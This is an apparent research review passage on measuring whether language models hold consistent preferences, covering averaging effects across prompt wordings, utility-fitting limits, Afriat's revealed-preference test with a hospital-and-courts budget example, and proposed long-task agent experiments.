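Averaging can create an order that none of the original answers had. Suppose a council asks a model which of two services most needs money, using two different wordings. The percentages show how often it picks the first service in each pair:

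| | First wording | Second wording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals over schools | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Schools over courts | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Hospitals over courts | 40% | 90% | 65% |

With the first wording, the model prefers hospitals to schools, schools to courts, and courts to hospitals. With the second, it reverses all three preferences. The averages rank hospitals first, schools second and courts last, although neither set of answers does. Wasson and colleagues show that averaging can also turn consistent rankings into a cycle.

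Part of the disagreement is therefore about how to count a changed answer. When swapping the order of the options changes the model's choice, Mazeika and colleagues record indifference, while Wasson and colleagues record instability. An average shows which way a model leans overall, but a hospital that asks a question once gets an answer that may depend on which option it listed first.

A utility function can also fit a fixed list of outcomes without covering any others. Fitting assigns one number to each of the 500 outcomes, and the held-back answers involve only new pairs of those same outcomes. If a model prefers a new clinic to a new courtroom, two numbers can represent that preference, but they don't determine how the model would rank a better clinic. The ladders introduced new cases of this kind.

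Some ladder failures are compatible with a single ordering. If a better version beats the fixed statement 80% of the time and a worse one beats it 90%, the model still prefers both to the fixed statement. The Thurstonian formula allows this if the better version's utility varies more. But if the worse version wins more than half the time and the better version less than half, the preferences form a cycle, because the model prefers the better version to the worse one, the worse one to the fixed statement, and the fixed statement to the better version. The overall pass rate doesn't separate these two kinds of failure.

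Zhou and Ackerman's results don't contradict the fitted utilities either. The models they tested passed the test of consistent choice, but wrote no better when the writing was for an outcome they had chosen. The fitted utilities describe how a model answers a certain kind of question, and only a separate experiment can show whether they affect anything else it does.

### Testing choices with Afriat's theorem

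*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes more systematic tests of consistency. One uses a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat about how people spend money. Researchers would give a model a role, a budget and a list of prices, record what it buys, and repeat this with different prices.

Suppose an AI has £100,000 a month to spend on operations and court hearings. In May an operation costs £1,000 and a hearing £2,000, and the AI buys 20 operations and 40 hearings. In June the prices are swapped, and it buys 40 operations and 20 hearings. June's combination would have cost only £80,000 in May, so in May the AI apparently preferred the combination it bought. But May's combination would also have cost only £80,000 in June, so in June it apparently had the opposite preference. If more of each service is always better, no single utility function can explain both choices.

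Contradictions can also involve a longer chain of purchases. Afriat proved that a single utility function can explain all the choices if, and only if, they contain no contradictions. The theorem applies to a finite list of purchases, so researchers can check a model without asking it about every possible combination.

They can also measure how serious a contradiction is by shrinking the budgets used in the comparisons until the contradictions disappear. In the example this happens at 80% of the original budget, so the AI scores 0.8, while a fully consistent buyer scores 1. Andrews suggests that developers could use the shortfall, here 0.2, as a penalty in training.

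GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 on such a test in 2023, higher than people in similar experiments. But the test used relatively few budgets, each covering only two goods, so the model had limited opportunity to make inconsistent choices. Andrews recommends harder tests with more goods, and rewording the same problem to see whether the answer changes.

Even a perfect score would not identify the model's objective, because many utility functions can fit the same purchases. A model could also pass separate tests on groceries and pensions without having a common scale for both.

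### From single answers to long tasks

Mazeika and colleagues provide the best evidence that more capable systems move towards one ordering across domains, because they put very different outcomes on one scale and found a better fit in larger models. Zhou and Ackerman fitted each domain separately, so their 94.4% is evidence of four orderings per model, not one. *Incoherent Values?* gives reason to doubt that size alone produces consistency, though reasoning may help. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested whether models meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and, according to Andrews, found widespread violations, though fewer when models reasoned more.

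Even a clear trend might have little to do with the pressure that coherence arguments describe, in which agents must be consistent or lose money. That pressure gives an agent no reason to have the same preferences as other agents. Yet Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of more capable models increasingly resemble one another, and they suspect that this is because developers train them on much of the same text. The models could be picking up common opinions from that text.

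The results may not apply to agents that developers train on tasks lasting days or months. The models tested mostly answered single questions or wrote single pieces, and they faced no penalty for contradicting themselves. Zhou and Ackerman also left out the latest frontier models because of the cost. Training on long tasks could penalize wasteful reversals and make agents more consistent, but perhaps only within the work they were trained to do.

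A more informative experiment would have an agent run a simulated city for a year, paying for hospitals, schools and courts from one budget. Researchers could vary the prices and apply Afriat's test to the agent's spending before and after training on such jobs. If its score rose, they could move the agent to a different city with unfamiliar services and test whether the same utility function predicted its spending there.
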